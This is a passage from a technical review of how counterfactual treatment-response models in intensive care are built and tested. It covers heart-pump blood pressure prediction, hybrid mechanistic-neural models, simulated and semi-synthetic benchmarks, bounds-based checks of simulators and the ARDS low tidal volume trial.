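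The researchers tested the method on the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. On a collection of 10,030 videos, the average error was 5.40 percentage points, compared with 5.62 for a network that predicted the ejection fraction without equations. On a collection of 500 videos, the errors were 6.81 with the equations and 6.58 without. Including the physiology barely changed the accuracy. But many combinations of the seven constants produce the same two volumes, so accurate volumes don't show that the constants are right.

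One result suggests that the constants contain extra information. Physicians had identified 263 patients with mitral stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle. The researchers had not used this diagnosis in training, and the ejection fraction alone could not predict it. But the average simulated relationship between pressure and volume differed between 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it, in the way cardiologists would expect.

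Kuang and colleagues then added a surgically implanted heart pump to each patient's equations. The average simulated ejection fraction rose by 17.6 percent in one collection and 18.9 percent in the other, in line with published results for real implants. This agreement supports the equations for the average patient, but the researchers had no measured pressures or resistances to compare with the simulated ones, and they name this as the main limit on clinical use.

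It matters for a question about MAP, because the resistance of the body's blood vessels was not among the seven constants and stayed at the same textbook value for everyone, about 16.7 in the units of the example. By the simple equation, losing 0.7 litres per minute of flow would then lower every patient's MAP by 11.7 mmHg. But the fall would be 8.4 mmHg for a patient whose true resistance is 12, and 16.8 mmHg for one whose true resistance is 24.

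Kuang and colleagues call their fitted models digital twins, but Lwele and Chikweto use the term more narrowly. They call a model with no connection to a stream of patient data a digital model, and one that updates itself from such a stream a digital shadow. In a digital twin, the predictions also feed back into the patient's care. By these definitions, a model fitted once to a single video is a digital model. A twin of a pump patient would re-estimate the heart's reserve after every change of pump level, which would correct its error after each change but not before it.

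### Simulated runs as training data

A simulator can also generate artificial patients to train a neural network. Sun and colleagues did this for the Domain Adversarial Neural Process, their model of the Impella. They ran a circuit model of the heart at all nine levels, P1 to P9, with heart rates from 40 to 300 beats per minute and wide ranges for how strongly the heart contracts and how quickly it relaxes.

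Clinicians seldom set the pump to a low level for patients with very weak hearts. The simulated data include every heart state at every pump level, so the patient's condition has no influence on the setting. This removes confounding from the simulated half of the training data and supplies combinations that are rare in the real half.

The simulator gave one result for each combination of inputs, and the researchers turned these results into time series by sampling them with random noise. They also shifted and rescaled the series to imitate inputs they had left out. The series therefore contain information about how pressure depends on the level but little about how a patient adapts over 15 minutes. Heart rate and contraction strength are inputs, so the simulator doesn't calculate how they would change after staff lower the level. It also tends to give lower pressures than real patients have,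 most often between 70 and 90 mmHg, compared with 90 to 100 in the real data.

If the researchers had only pooled the two kinds of data, the network could have learned one rule for simulated cases and another for real ones. To prevent this, they added a classifier that predicts from the network's internal summary whether a case is simulated or real, and they trained the rest of the network to make that prediction difficult. The aim is for whatever the network learns from simulated patients to apply to real ones too. The Counterfactual Recurrent Network uses the same technique to hide the next treatment setting from its summary.

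All 211 real patients had the pump for a high-risk coronary artery procedure. The table shows the mean absolute error, in mmHg, for the same type of network after different kinds of training. Trend accuracy is how often the model correctly predicted whether the pressure would rise, fall or stay steady.

| Training data | All series | Rising | Falling | Steady | Trend accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
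| Real only | 8.68 | 6.90 | 15.34 | 7.63 | 0.52 |
| Simulated only | 7.36 | 9.72 | 8.79 | 6.25 | 0.64 |
| Both, pooled | 7.55 | 9.23 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 0.61 |
| Both, made to look alike | 6.65 | 6.94 | 8.46 | 5.36 | 0.70 |

Simulated data helped most with predicting falling pressure, which matters most when a team is weaning a patient. They nearly halved the error for falling pressure, whichever way the researchers used them. Making the simulated and real data look alike mainly helped with rising and steady pressure. Rebalancing the real data so that rising and falling series made up more of the training did not have the same effect and left the overall error at 8.84.

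Two of the differences are less impressive than they look. The error with simulated data only was 7.36 ± 0.91, and the final model's 6.65 is within that range. About 65 percent of the series were steady, so a model that always predicted "steady" would have a trend accuracy of about 0.65 if every series counted equally. The variant that the researchers rejected for doing worse on changing pressure also had a trend accuracy of 0.70.

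Sun and colleagues scored every model on the levels that clinicians had chosen, so the errors cover only the part of the problem for which real data exist. Suppose lowering the pump leads to a MAP of 84.6 in real patients, because their hearts compensate, and to 77.4 in the simulator, which leaves compensation out. At levels that staff often use, the real records can correct the simulator's answer. At a level that staff never use for such patients, the network has only the simulator's 77.4 to learn from, and the test can't reveal the error. Hiding the source of each case makes the error harder to notice, because the network is supposed to treat real and simulated patients alike.

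### A mechanistic core with a learned correction

A hybrid model keeps the equations running inside the prediction and trains a neural network to correct them. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, write the change in a patient's state as

rate of change = (known dynamics + correction) + (known treatment effect + correction) × dose

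The corrections are neural networks. Separating the treatment from everything else is meant to distinguish the effect of a dose from changes that would have happened anyway. If researchers train all the parts together, the networks often produce the whole prediction and the equations contribute nothing. Meir and colleagues therefore set the constants of the equations first, freeze them, and then train the corrections.

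The researchers first tested the method on a simulated pendulum. The true system was a swinging cylinder, but the model's equations described a weight at a single point. They simulated 5,000 swings with a constant twisting force between 10 and 12 units, then tested the models both within that range and at forces of 12.5 to 13.5. Within the training range, the hybrid and a purely learned model were about equally accurate, and the equations alone were the least accurate. Outside it, all three had larger errors, but the hybrid's were the smallest. When the researchers changed the force halfway through a swing to values as low as 6, the hybrid's advantage over the learned model grew with the distance from the training range.

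The second test concerned propofol, a drug that puts patients to sleep for surgery. The model has to find the starting dose that brings the concentration in the brain closest to a target. The model's equations came from a 1998 study of 24 healthy adults and describe how the drug moves between the blood, muscle and fat. The researchers took the age, sex, weight and height of 12,155 real patients from an intensive care database, but they simulated the patients' drug concentrations with a newer model based on about 1,000 people. They trained only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less.

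| Test patients | Most accurate dose | Least accurate dose |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training patients | Learned model | Equations alone |
| Over 60 or body mass index over 30 | Hybrid | Equations alone |
| Over 60 and body mass index over 30 | Hybrid | Learned model |

The learned model was best where it had data and worst where it was furthest from them, while the hybrid stayed more accurate there. But both tests favoured the hybrid, because its core had the right form everywhere, including outside the training range. The cylinder and the point weight follow the same equation, in which the acceleration is −A sin(angle) + B × force, and only the formulas for A and B differ. The two propofol models also share a three-compartment structure. When a heart pump goes into suction, the form of the response changes, and a core without suction would be wrong in the cases where the hybrid relies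 on it most.

The method also assumes that the whole treatment schedule is fixed in advance. The schedule may depend on recorded characteristics such as age, but not on how the patient's state develops. This is reasonable for a starting dose of propofol, which takes only a few minutes to give, but not for a heart pump, because staff adjust its level in response to changes in pressure.

The thousand pump patients show what could happen if the assumption fails. The high setting raised every patient's pressure by 5 mmHg, but in records that didn't show who was stable, it appeared to lower pressure by 10 mmHg. Suppose a hybrid model starts with equations that correctly predict +5. Its correction is trained to reduce the error on those records, so it learns −15, and the full model predicts −10. Freezing the equations doesn't prevent this, because the correction can still learn −15.

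Meir and colleagues recommend hybrids when knowledge is relevant but incomplete. If the equations are very poor, a purely learned model may do better, and if they are already accurate, a correction may only add noise. A developer has to judge which case applies, and has no data to help with a setting that nobody has used.

### Accurate hybrids with the wrong sign

Research on blood glucose shows that hybrid models can get the direction of an effect wrong in practice. In *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes during the 30 minutes after exercise, when it can fall dangerously low. They started from the UVA/Padova simulator, a detailed set of equations for insulin and glucose that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of preclinical trials for developing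 automatic insulin systems. The real data covered 143 exercise sessions by 78 people.

The researchers compared increasingly flexible models, starting with the simulator alone. Some hybrids let the simulator's constants vary over time or added a correction. Another kept only the simulator's rules about which quantities may affect which, and learned all the effects from data. Ordinary neural networks included no physiology. The hybrids generally predicted glucose better than either the simulator or the ordinary networks.

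The researchers then gave each model three options, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, and checked whether it picked the one that would lead to the highest glucose. Random guessing is wrong 67 percent of the time. Hybrids with more freedom made more errors, and most of the hybrids and ordinary networks did no better than guessing. The hybrid that kept only the wiring predicted that carbohydrate lowers glucose.

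The reason is that people usually take insulin when they eat. Zou and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simple simulation in which one input raises the outcome, like carbohydrate, and another lowers it, like insulin. The second input was almost exactly 1.5 times the first. The true effects per unit are +1 and −1, but other pairs of effects fit the data just as well:

| Effect of carbohydrate | Effect of insulin | Combined effect of 1 unit of carbohydrate and 1.5 of insulin |
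|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

In the last row both effects have the wrong sign, yet the forecasts are as accurate as with the true values. This can happen because the data lack people who took one input without the other, just as the ventilator records contained few patients with a high peak pressure and a low plateau pressure. It does not require a hidden confounder, since the data include both inputs.

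Zou and colleagues solved this by adding knowledge about the ranking of treatments. During training they showed the model groups of three hypothetical treatments for which physiologists know the order, for example that more insulin means lower glucose. They then minimized

(1 − α) × prediction error + α × ranking error

where α sets how much the rankings count. With a larger α, all the models made fewer ranking errors, and the hybrids improved fastest. Their forecasts stayed about as accurate over a wide range of α. Only at α = 1, where the forecasts no longer count, did the accuracy of every model suffer.

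The test results partly reflect the training, because both used the same kinds of ranking. Somewhat reassuringly, models trained on rankings for carbohydrate and insulin separately also ranked combinations of the two better than models without this training. But rankings do not measure the size of an effect, so a model in which 50 grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by 5 mg/dL passes the test as easily as one in which they raise it by 80 mg/dL.

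The same idea could work for a heart pump, with the rule that raising the pump level raises MAP. This rule would have prevented the −10 in the thousand patients. But it is false for a patient close to suction, so a model trained to follow it everywhere would recommend increasing the speed in patients who would be harmed by the increase.

Later work has concentrated on prediction. The UVA/Padova model takes only two inputs but has more than 20 hidden quantities, which makes it easy to overfit. *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* (Zou and Tian, 2025) presents a method that simplifies the model automatically. The method merges feedback loops, adds shortcuts between distant parts and penalizes every connection, so that training removes connections that don't improve the forecast. Zou and Tian used 342 series from 105 people, and each series had 210 minutes of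 history and 60 minutes to predict. The simplified hybrid was more accurate than ordinary neural networks and had fewer parameters.

Zou and Tian scored their models on forecasts, not rankings, and did not include a ranking error in training. The earlier results suggest that such a model could still get the sign of a treatment effect wrong. Zou and Tian also warn that models with different wiring can fit the same data equally well, so they treat the connections that survive as hypotheses, not as the true causal structure. For example, their method removed the loops for glucagon, a hormone that raises low blood sugar. This might mean that the glucagon response, which is impaired in diabetes, also stays weak when exercise causes low blood sugar.

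*PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) runs the simulator's equations separately and gives the results to an LSTM as extra inputs, which is simpler than training a network through the equations. But the LSTM can learn to use these inputs in any way that improves the forecast, so the design doesn't guarantee that a larger insulin dose lowers the predicted glucose.

### Simulators learned from records alone

Some systems that researchers call simulators contain no equations for physiology. For *Organ-Agents*, Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the records of 7,134 intensive care patients with sepsis and 7,895 without. Each of nine models generates the measurements for one organ system, such as the heart and circulation or the kidneys. One component chooses which organ systems each model consults, and another corrects errors as they build up over a simulated 12 hours.

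Chang and colleagues argue that models based on fixed equations are too rigid to follow the whole body through an illness. This criticism is fair because nobody has reliable equations for all 125 variables in their data. Their system also imitates real patients well, and fifteen critical care physicians rated the realism of its simulated patients at 3.9 out of 5 on average. However, its errors for the heart, lungs and nervous system were 20 to 30 percent higher at two other hospitals than on the original data.

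Chang and colleagues tested what-if answers by comparing two treatments for sepsis patients: fluid within an hour of diagnosis, and fluid after three to six hours. They simulated late fluid for each patient who had received it early, and early fluid for each patient who had received it late. They then matched the simulated patients to real ones with similar recorded characteristics who had received that treatment. The two groups had similar measurements, with mean squared errors between 0.16 and 0.32, and similar scores for severity of illness. They conclude that the system has strong counterfactual abilities.

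A model that has learned only the pattern in the records could pass the same test. Take the thousand pump patients again, with no record of who was stable. A model trained on these records predicts a MAP of 65 at the high setting. If researchers simulate the high setting for the 500 patients who had the low one, the simulated mean is 65. The real patients at the high setting also have a mean of 65, so the agreement is perfect. But 400 of the 500 simulated patients were stable, and their true mean at the high setting would have been

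(400 × 85 + 100 × 60) / 500 = 80.

The prediction is 15 mmHg too low, but the comparison shows no error. Matching patients on recorded characteristics can't help, because the records omit the characteristic that matters. In the sepsis test, doctors may have given early fluid to patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody wrote down.

A learned simulator can generate any number of patients, but they add no information about treatment beyond what is in its training records. If those records include no unstable patients at the low setting, the simulated pressures for such patients will be whatever the network's architecture happens to imply, no matter how many patients it generates. The equations in a mechanistic simulator add results from experiments outside the hospital. A learned simulator could gain similar information if a computer had chosen the settings at random for some of the patients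 in its training records, but only about the settings the computer was allowed to try.

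## How can the answers be tested when only one outcome is ever observed?

Staff can easily check a blood pressure forecast against the next readings, but nobody can check most what-if predictions this way, because each patient follows only one plan.

Developers can score predictions for the settings that staff did choose. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 500 test records from real intensive care patients. They argue that a small error on these outcomes tightens their bound on the model's overall error, but the bound also depends on the difference between the treatment groups, which this score doesn't measure. Among the thousand pump patients, the model that got the sign of the effect wrong had the smallest error on recorded outcomes. Better tests need information from outside the record, which can come from a simulation, a limit on what is possible, or an experiment.

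### Simulated tumours

The most common test uses simulated cancer patients. In 2018, Lim and colleagues used a published set of equations for lung tumours to test their recurrent marginal structural network. Researchers have since used the same equations to test G-Net, the Causal Transformer and many other models.

*Beyond Low Error* (Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski, 2026) describes a simulation that draws a starting tumour volume for each patient, along with constants for how fast the tumour grows and how strongly it responds to treatment. An equation then updates the volume once a day, depending on whether the patient had chemotherapy, radiotherapy, both or neither. To find out what another plan would have done, the computer reruns the simulation for the same patient under that plan, starting from the same day and using the same random disturbances.

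The computer also decides who gets treated. Larger tumours make treatment more likely, and γ sets how much more. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026), which uses the same simulator, describes the chance as a logistic function of the mean tumour diameter over the previous 15 days. In the usual version it is

chance of treatment = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (D / D_max − 0.5)))

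where D is that mean diameter and D_max is the largest diameter in the simulator. The computer draws chemotherapy and radiotherapy separately, each with this chance:

| γ | D at 25% of the maximum | D at 50% | D at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 10 | 8% | 50% | 92% |

At γ = 0, treatment is decided by a coin toss, as in a randomised trial. At γ = 10, a tumour at three quarters of the maximum diameter receives neither treatment on only 0.6 percent of days, so a model has almost no examples of what happens to such a tumour untreated.

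Whatever the value of γ, treatment depends only on past tumour sizes, which the records contain, and the probability of treatment is never exactly zero. The three assumptions therefore hold by design. A low error shows that a method can handle recorded confounding in one artificial disease, but not that the assumptions hold in a hospital.

A model can even get a fairly low error without responding to the plan. Zmysłowski and colleagues trained 13 published models on 10,000 simulated patients at γ = 10 and had them predict tumour volume five days ahead. In a widely used version of the test, each proposed plan contains one dose of one treatment on one of the five days. The researchers also tried random plans, in which a coin toss decides each treatment on each day. The table gives some of the errors as a percentage of the volume at which the simulator counts the patient as dead, about 1,150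 cm³:

| Model | One dose in five days | Random plans |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Growth Network (the researchers' own) | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Persistence (repeats the last volume) | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Causal Transformer | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| G-Net | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Counterfactual Recurrent Network | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Mean volume in the training data, for everyone | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | 20.1 | 25.4 |

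With single doses, persistence beat ten of the 13 published models. The choice of plan accounted for only 5.5 percent of the variation in final tumour volume, so ignoring it added little error. With random plans, that share rose to 21.5 percent, and persistence beat only two of the published models. Some of those models might do better with more tuning, since the researchers reused settings chosen for γ = 4 and shortened the training of several networks.

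The average error can mislead under random plans too, because the tenth of cases with the largest tumours produced 84 to 94 percent of the squared error. The researchers therefore also measured how well each model predicted the differences between plans for the same patient. Suppose a patient's MAP would be 75 at P6 and 68 at P4, and a model predicts 68 at P6 and 75 at P4. Its mean over the two levels is right, but predicting 71.5 at both levels would be more accurate each time. In each of the five groups with the smallest tumours, 12 of the 13 published models predicted the differences between plans less accurately than a model that ignored the plan.

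The Masked Growth Network did better because the researchers designed it around the simulator, which multiplies the previous day's tumour volume by a factor to get each new volume. The network also predicts a factor by which to multiply the last observed volume, and its forecast for each day can use only the doses up to that day. When the researchers replaced the multiplication with an addition, the errors rose. Multiplication works here because the simulator uses it, but a patient's blood pressure need not follow the same rule. The network also overestimated the effect of a small dose of radiotherapy at every tumour size.

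*IGC-Net* and other methods each ranked first in their own developers' tests, possibly because the test data suited the method. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) says that papers often introduce a new statistical method together with new simulated data, which makes results hard to compare. It proposes that researchers publish new methods and new test data separately and add both to a shared collection.

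A more detailed simulator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test for forecasting models, found that its simulators became unreliable outside the range of values they were built for. It uses them only to generate realistic background series and defines the effects of interventions with smooth formulas. This gives exact answers, but it favours models that assume smooth responses, and it would leave out abrupt changes such as suction in a heart pump.

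### Real records with invented responses

Semi-synthetic tests start from real patient data. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* introduced a widely used one that combines real vital signs from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Researchers can therefore set the amount of confounding and know every potential outcome.

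Li and colleagues found two weaknesses in this test. The true average effect was zero in 71 percent of the combinations of outcome, treatment and horizon, so always predicting "no effect" does well. An early version of their model, ICare-DT, had a mean error of 0.021 for the average effect, compared with 0.017 for always predicting zero. The test also supplies a new outcome value every hour, whereas in the real records they studied, heart rate changed in 57 percent of hours and creatinine, the blood measure of kidney function, in only 4 percent. A drug's effect on creatinine appears in the record only when someone measures it.

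A harder test used the records of 400 patients from another database, eICU, with simulated doses of a drug and a response of known size added to the real values. In the main version, the drug was phenylephrine, a vasopressor. It changed the heart rate by a different amount in each patient, up to 11.25 beats per minute. The altered heart rate appeared in the record only in hours when the real one had changed. Simulated dosing lasted two days and then stopped for 36 hours. The models had to predict how much each patient's heart rate would differ over 12 hours between continuous dosing and no dosing.

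To check that the generated data were realistic, the researchers trained a classifier to tell generated records from real ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.9999 on a version that wrote a new value every hour and 0.572 on the corrected version. On the sets of 400 patients, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, just under the limit of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. But it missed a heart-rate shift of 15 beats per minute that they had added deliberately, so they call passing this test weak evidence that the data are realistic.

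None of 16 standard methods, including the Causal Transformer and G-Net, predicted how the effect differed between patients better than assuming no effect for anyone. A method given the form of the simulated response explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the effects. The result counts less against the 16 methods than it seems to, because no patient had received continuous dosing after a break. Positivity therefore failed for this question, and every method had to extrapolate.

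The researchers' own module for predicting treatment responses, ICare-RH, did well on fully simulated patients, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the true effects. On the real records, they first ran a placebo check, using copies without the added response. They required the predicted effects to vary between patients at most a quarter as much in these copies as with the response present. In the three sets of records, the predictions varied 0.43, 0.64 and 1.05 times as much, so the module failed the check and the researchers did not compare its predictions with the true effects. The module may have mistaken a slow drift in heart rate for a drug effect.

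### Looking for predictions that must be wrong

Semi-synthetic tests assess a method on invented responses. Cornish and colleagues test a simulator against real responses, using the worst-case bounds described earlier to look for cases in which the records prove it wrong. When 30 percent of patients followed the plan, those bounds put the true average MAP between 49.6 and 98.6, so a simulator that gives an average of 45 must be wrong.

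They applied this to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. The test covered the first four hours in intensive care, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each hour. The researchers used 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them.

Each hypothesis was about the average of one measurement, such as chloride in the blood, in one group of patients after one sequence of treatments. The hypothesis was either that the simulator's average was not below the lower bound or that it was not above the upper bound. The researchers tested 1,442 hypotheses with 26,115 simulated runs. They set the rejection threshold so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5 percent.

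They rejected hypotheses for ten of the 14 quantities they tested. The table shows six of the ten, along with the results from Manski's original bounds, which ignore how patients responded during treatment:

| Quantity | Rejected | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
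| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |

Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and consistently too high for sodium and glucose, so its developers know where to start.

Cornish and colleagues show that a simpler check, comparing the simulator's output with the records of patients who received the same treatment, can mislead. In one comparison of bicarbonate levels, Pulse came close to the recorded averages, but the bounds showed it was wrong in the first hour. In another, it was further from the records but could still have been right. For glucose, two pairs of almost identical charts led to opposite conclusions.

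The verdicts differ because the same gap between simulator and records means different things depending on how many patients followed the plan. In the pump example, again with a MAP between 40 and 110 and a recorded mean of 72:

| Share who followed the plan | Simulator's average | Possible range of the true average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76 | 70.4 to 73.9 | Wrong |
| 30% | 76 | 49.6 to 98.6 | Could be right |
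| 30% | 60 | 49.6 to 98.6 | Could be right |

Even a perfect simulator's predictions can differ from the records. In the earlier example of two hospitals with the same records, the first had a true average of 69.2, so a simulator that predicted it exactly would still be 2.8 below the recorded 72.

A simulator can pass the test and still be wrong. If 30 percent of patients followed the plan, simulators that gave 55, 76 and 95 would all pass, although at most one can be correct. The range is widest for treatments that few patients received, and those are the treatments for which clinicians most need a simulator. For systolic pressure, the researchers rejected only two of 154 hypotheses. This may be because the Pulse simulator predicts blood pressure well, or because the ranges were too wide to reveal its errors.

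### Hiding the treatment

Randomised trials measure treatment effects without confounding. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) used thousands of trials to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on knowing the treatment. The study covers the average results of whole trials, not how individual patients change over time.

Koyun extracted 9,996 comparisons between a treatment group and a control group from 7,207 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. One version of each model gets the full description of a trial. Another gets the same description without anything that names or describes the drug. The model's skill is

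1 − (squared error with the drug shown) / (squared error with the drug hidden)

A skill of zero means that knowing the drug doesn't help, and a negative skill means that it makes the predictions worse. Koyun trained one model on registry results posted before 2023 and compared it with three language models on 878 later comparisons. The first two columns show how much of the squared error each model removed, compared with always predicting the average effect:

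| Model | Drug shown | Drug hidden | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the registry | 21% | 30% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% | 0.20 |

Without the hidden version, all four models would seem to predict treatment effects. But the registry model had learned what results are typical for a disease, an outcome and a type of control group, and the drug's name only added noise. Claude Sonnet 5 gained something from the drug's name, but its skill was below the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the trial results would have allowed. When Koyun swapped the two groups in the description, Claude Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86 percent of cases and the registry model's in 7 percent.

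The skill may understate what a model knows about drugs, because the rest of the description gives hints about the hidden drug. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the type of hidden drug correctly in 45 percent of cases, against 2 percent by chance. The skill may also overstate this knowledge, because the language models could have seen the trial results in training. Koyun could check this only for Llama, on 217 comparisons from trials that ended after its training data cutoff. Llama's skill on these was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether seeing results in training had inflated the skill.

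Koyun considers a positive skill necessary but not sufficient, because a model could rely on something that merely accompanies the drug. The test also depends on randomisation. For the thousand pump patients, the model that got the sign of the effect wrong has a skill of 0.20 relative to the model that ignored the setting. In the hospital where a coin toss decides the setting, its skill is −0.31. A developer who hides the settings in ordinary records therefore learns only whether the settings help to forecast the outcome.

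### Side effects, opposite drugs and past trials

*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of the treatment responses predicted by a model of individual patients. The researchers trained the model, also called TWICE, on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients from one health system in Massachusetts. Like the sepsis model of Pickard and colleagues, it continues a patient's record event by event, and the researchers ask what-if questions by writing an order into the record. On 19 forecasting tasks, such as whether a patient will need a ventilator, it was as accurate as the best of 144 models trained specifically for those tasks.

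The researchers decided in advance which responses they expected. They began with side effects, because doctors rarely order a drug to cause them, so confounding by indication should matter less. TWICE predicted all four side effects in the expected direction. For example, insulin for high potassium raised the predicted chance of low blood sugar within six hours by 3.1 percentage points. They also tested adding an order for pantoprazole, a drug that protects the stomach and should not change blood pressure or potassium within hours. The added order changed the main predictions by at most 0.6 points, so the model did not treat every order as a sign of severe illness.

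The model failed a test that compared the right treatment for a problem with one that should make it worse. For patients with high potassium, it predicted that insulin would raise the chance of a lower reading within four hours by 1.8 points, and that potassium chloride, which adds potassium, would raise it by 1.3. For patients with low oxygen on a ventilator, turning the oxygen down improved the predicted saturation as much as turning it up. Norepinephrine, a drug that should raise blood pressure, lowered the predicted chance that the next mean arterial pressure would be at least 65. The wrong treatment did not make the predicted problem worse in any of the four situations with such a pair.

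The likely reason is confounding by indication, since doctors order these treatments in response to the problem. A simpler model based on decision trees made a larger error of the same kind with norepinephrine, predicting that it would lower the chance of an adequate MAP by 14.7 points, compared with 1.4 for TWICE. This suggests that the error comes more from the records than from the design of TWICE.

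Lyu and colleagues then imitated two randomised trials by selecting similar patients and setting their treatment to the one used in the trial. The ROSE trial found that early muscle paralysis did not change mortality among patients with severe lung failure. TWICE predicted a change of 1.3 points, which was within the trial's margin of error. In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone reduced the death rate of ventilated COVID-19 patients to 0.64 times the rate with usual care. TWICE predicted a risk of death 0.95 times that with usual care, and the two uncertainty intervals did not overlap.

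The agreement with ROSE is weak evidence for the model, because no order in either imitation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted chance of death by more than 2.5 percentage points. A model whose predictions didn't depend on treatment would also agree with any trial that found no effect. The comparison with RECOVERY was also imperfect, since TWICE had no COVID-19 test results and predicted deaths in hospital, whereas the trial counted deaths within 28 days.

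A new experiment would test a pump model more directly. Suppose 400 patients are randomised to P5 and 400 to P4 in the weaning steps described earlier, and mean MAP is 73 mmHg at P5 and 70 mmHg at P4, with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The difference is 3 mmHg, give or take about 1.1, which would rule out a model that predicts no difference or a difference of 10 mmHg. The experiment would check the average effect for such patients but not the effect for each one.

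### Credible for what?

Engineers and regulators judge whether a model is good enough for one particular purpose. Under ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, developers first state the question the model should help answer and its "context of use", meaning exactly how people will use the results. They then rate the model's risk, which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts that evidence into categories.

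Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* to a model of the lungs, gas exchange, the control of breathing and the ventilator. The model was intended for testing software that gradually reduces a ventilator's support, before the software is tried on patients. They rated the model's influence on the decision as medium because laboratory tests and clinical data would also count, and the consequences of an error as low because later checks would catch it before it harmed a patient. Together these ratings gave a medium-low risk.

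Hennigs and colleagues compared the model with clinical measurements and published results, and checked that it reproduced known responses of the body. They concluded that it was adequate for this use, but noted that they had too little evidence from living patients, that the patients might not be representative, and that the model needed testing on outside data. They did not run the simulated trial of the software. Their conclusion also depends on the low rating they gave to the consequences of an error. If a clinician used the same equations to choose a patient's next ventilator setting, an error could directly affect the patient, and the model would need much stronger evidence. They explicitly exclude that use.

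The cited precedent is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the FDA accepts in place of animal tests of automatic insulin systems. The acceptance does not cover predictions for a real person or other models built from the simulator, such as the hybrid model by Zou and colleagues, which got the effect of carbohydrate backwards.

### A better measurement and a worse treatment

A model can pass all of these tests for the measurement it predicts and still favour the wrong treatment. In the 1990s, doctors commonly ventilated patients with breaths of 10 to 15 mL per kilogram of body weight. Breaths this large may overstretch the lungs of patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs. The ARDS Network, a group of US hospitals, therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional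 tidal volumes* (2000). It compared starting tidal volumes (the size of one breath) of 12 and 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018) notes that the 432 patients with small breaths and the 429 with large ones had similar oxygen levels at the start, relative to the oxygen they were breathing. After that, the patients with small breaths needed more help to stay oxygenated. According to Relias Media's *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, they needed a higher oxygen fraction and more pressure between breaths during the first several days. But fewer of them died:

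| | Small breaths | Large breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and pressure needed in the first days | Higher | Lower |
| Mean airway pressure after breathing in, days 1 to 3 (cm of water) | 25 | 33 |
| Days without a ventilator, out of the first 28 | 12 | 10 |
| Died before going home and breathing unaided | 31.0% | 39.8% |

The trial stopped early because about nine more patients in every hundred died with large breaths than with smaller ones. A what-if model that perfectly predicted oxygenation over the next day would have favoured the large breaths.
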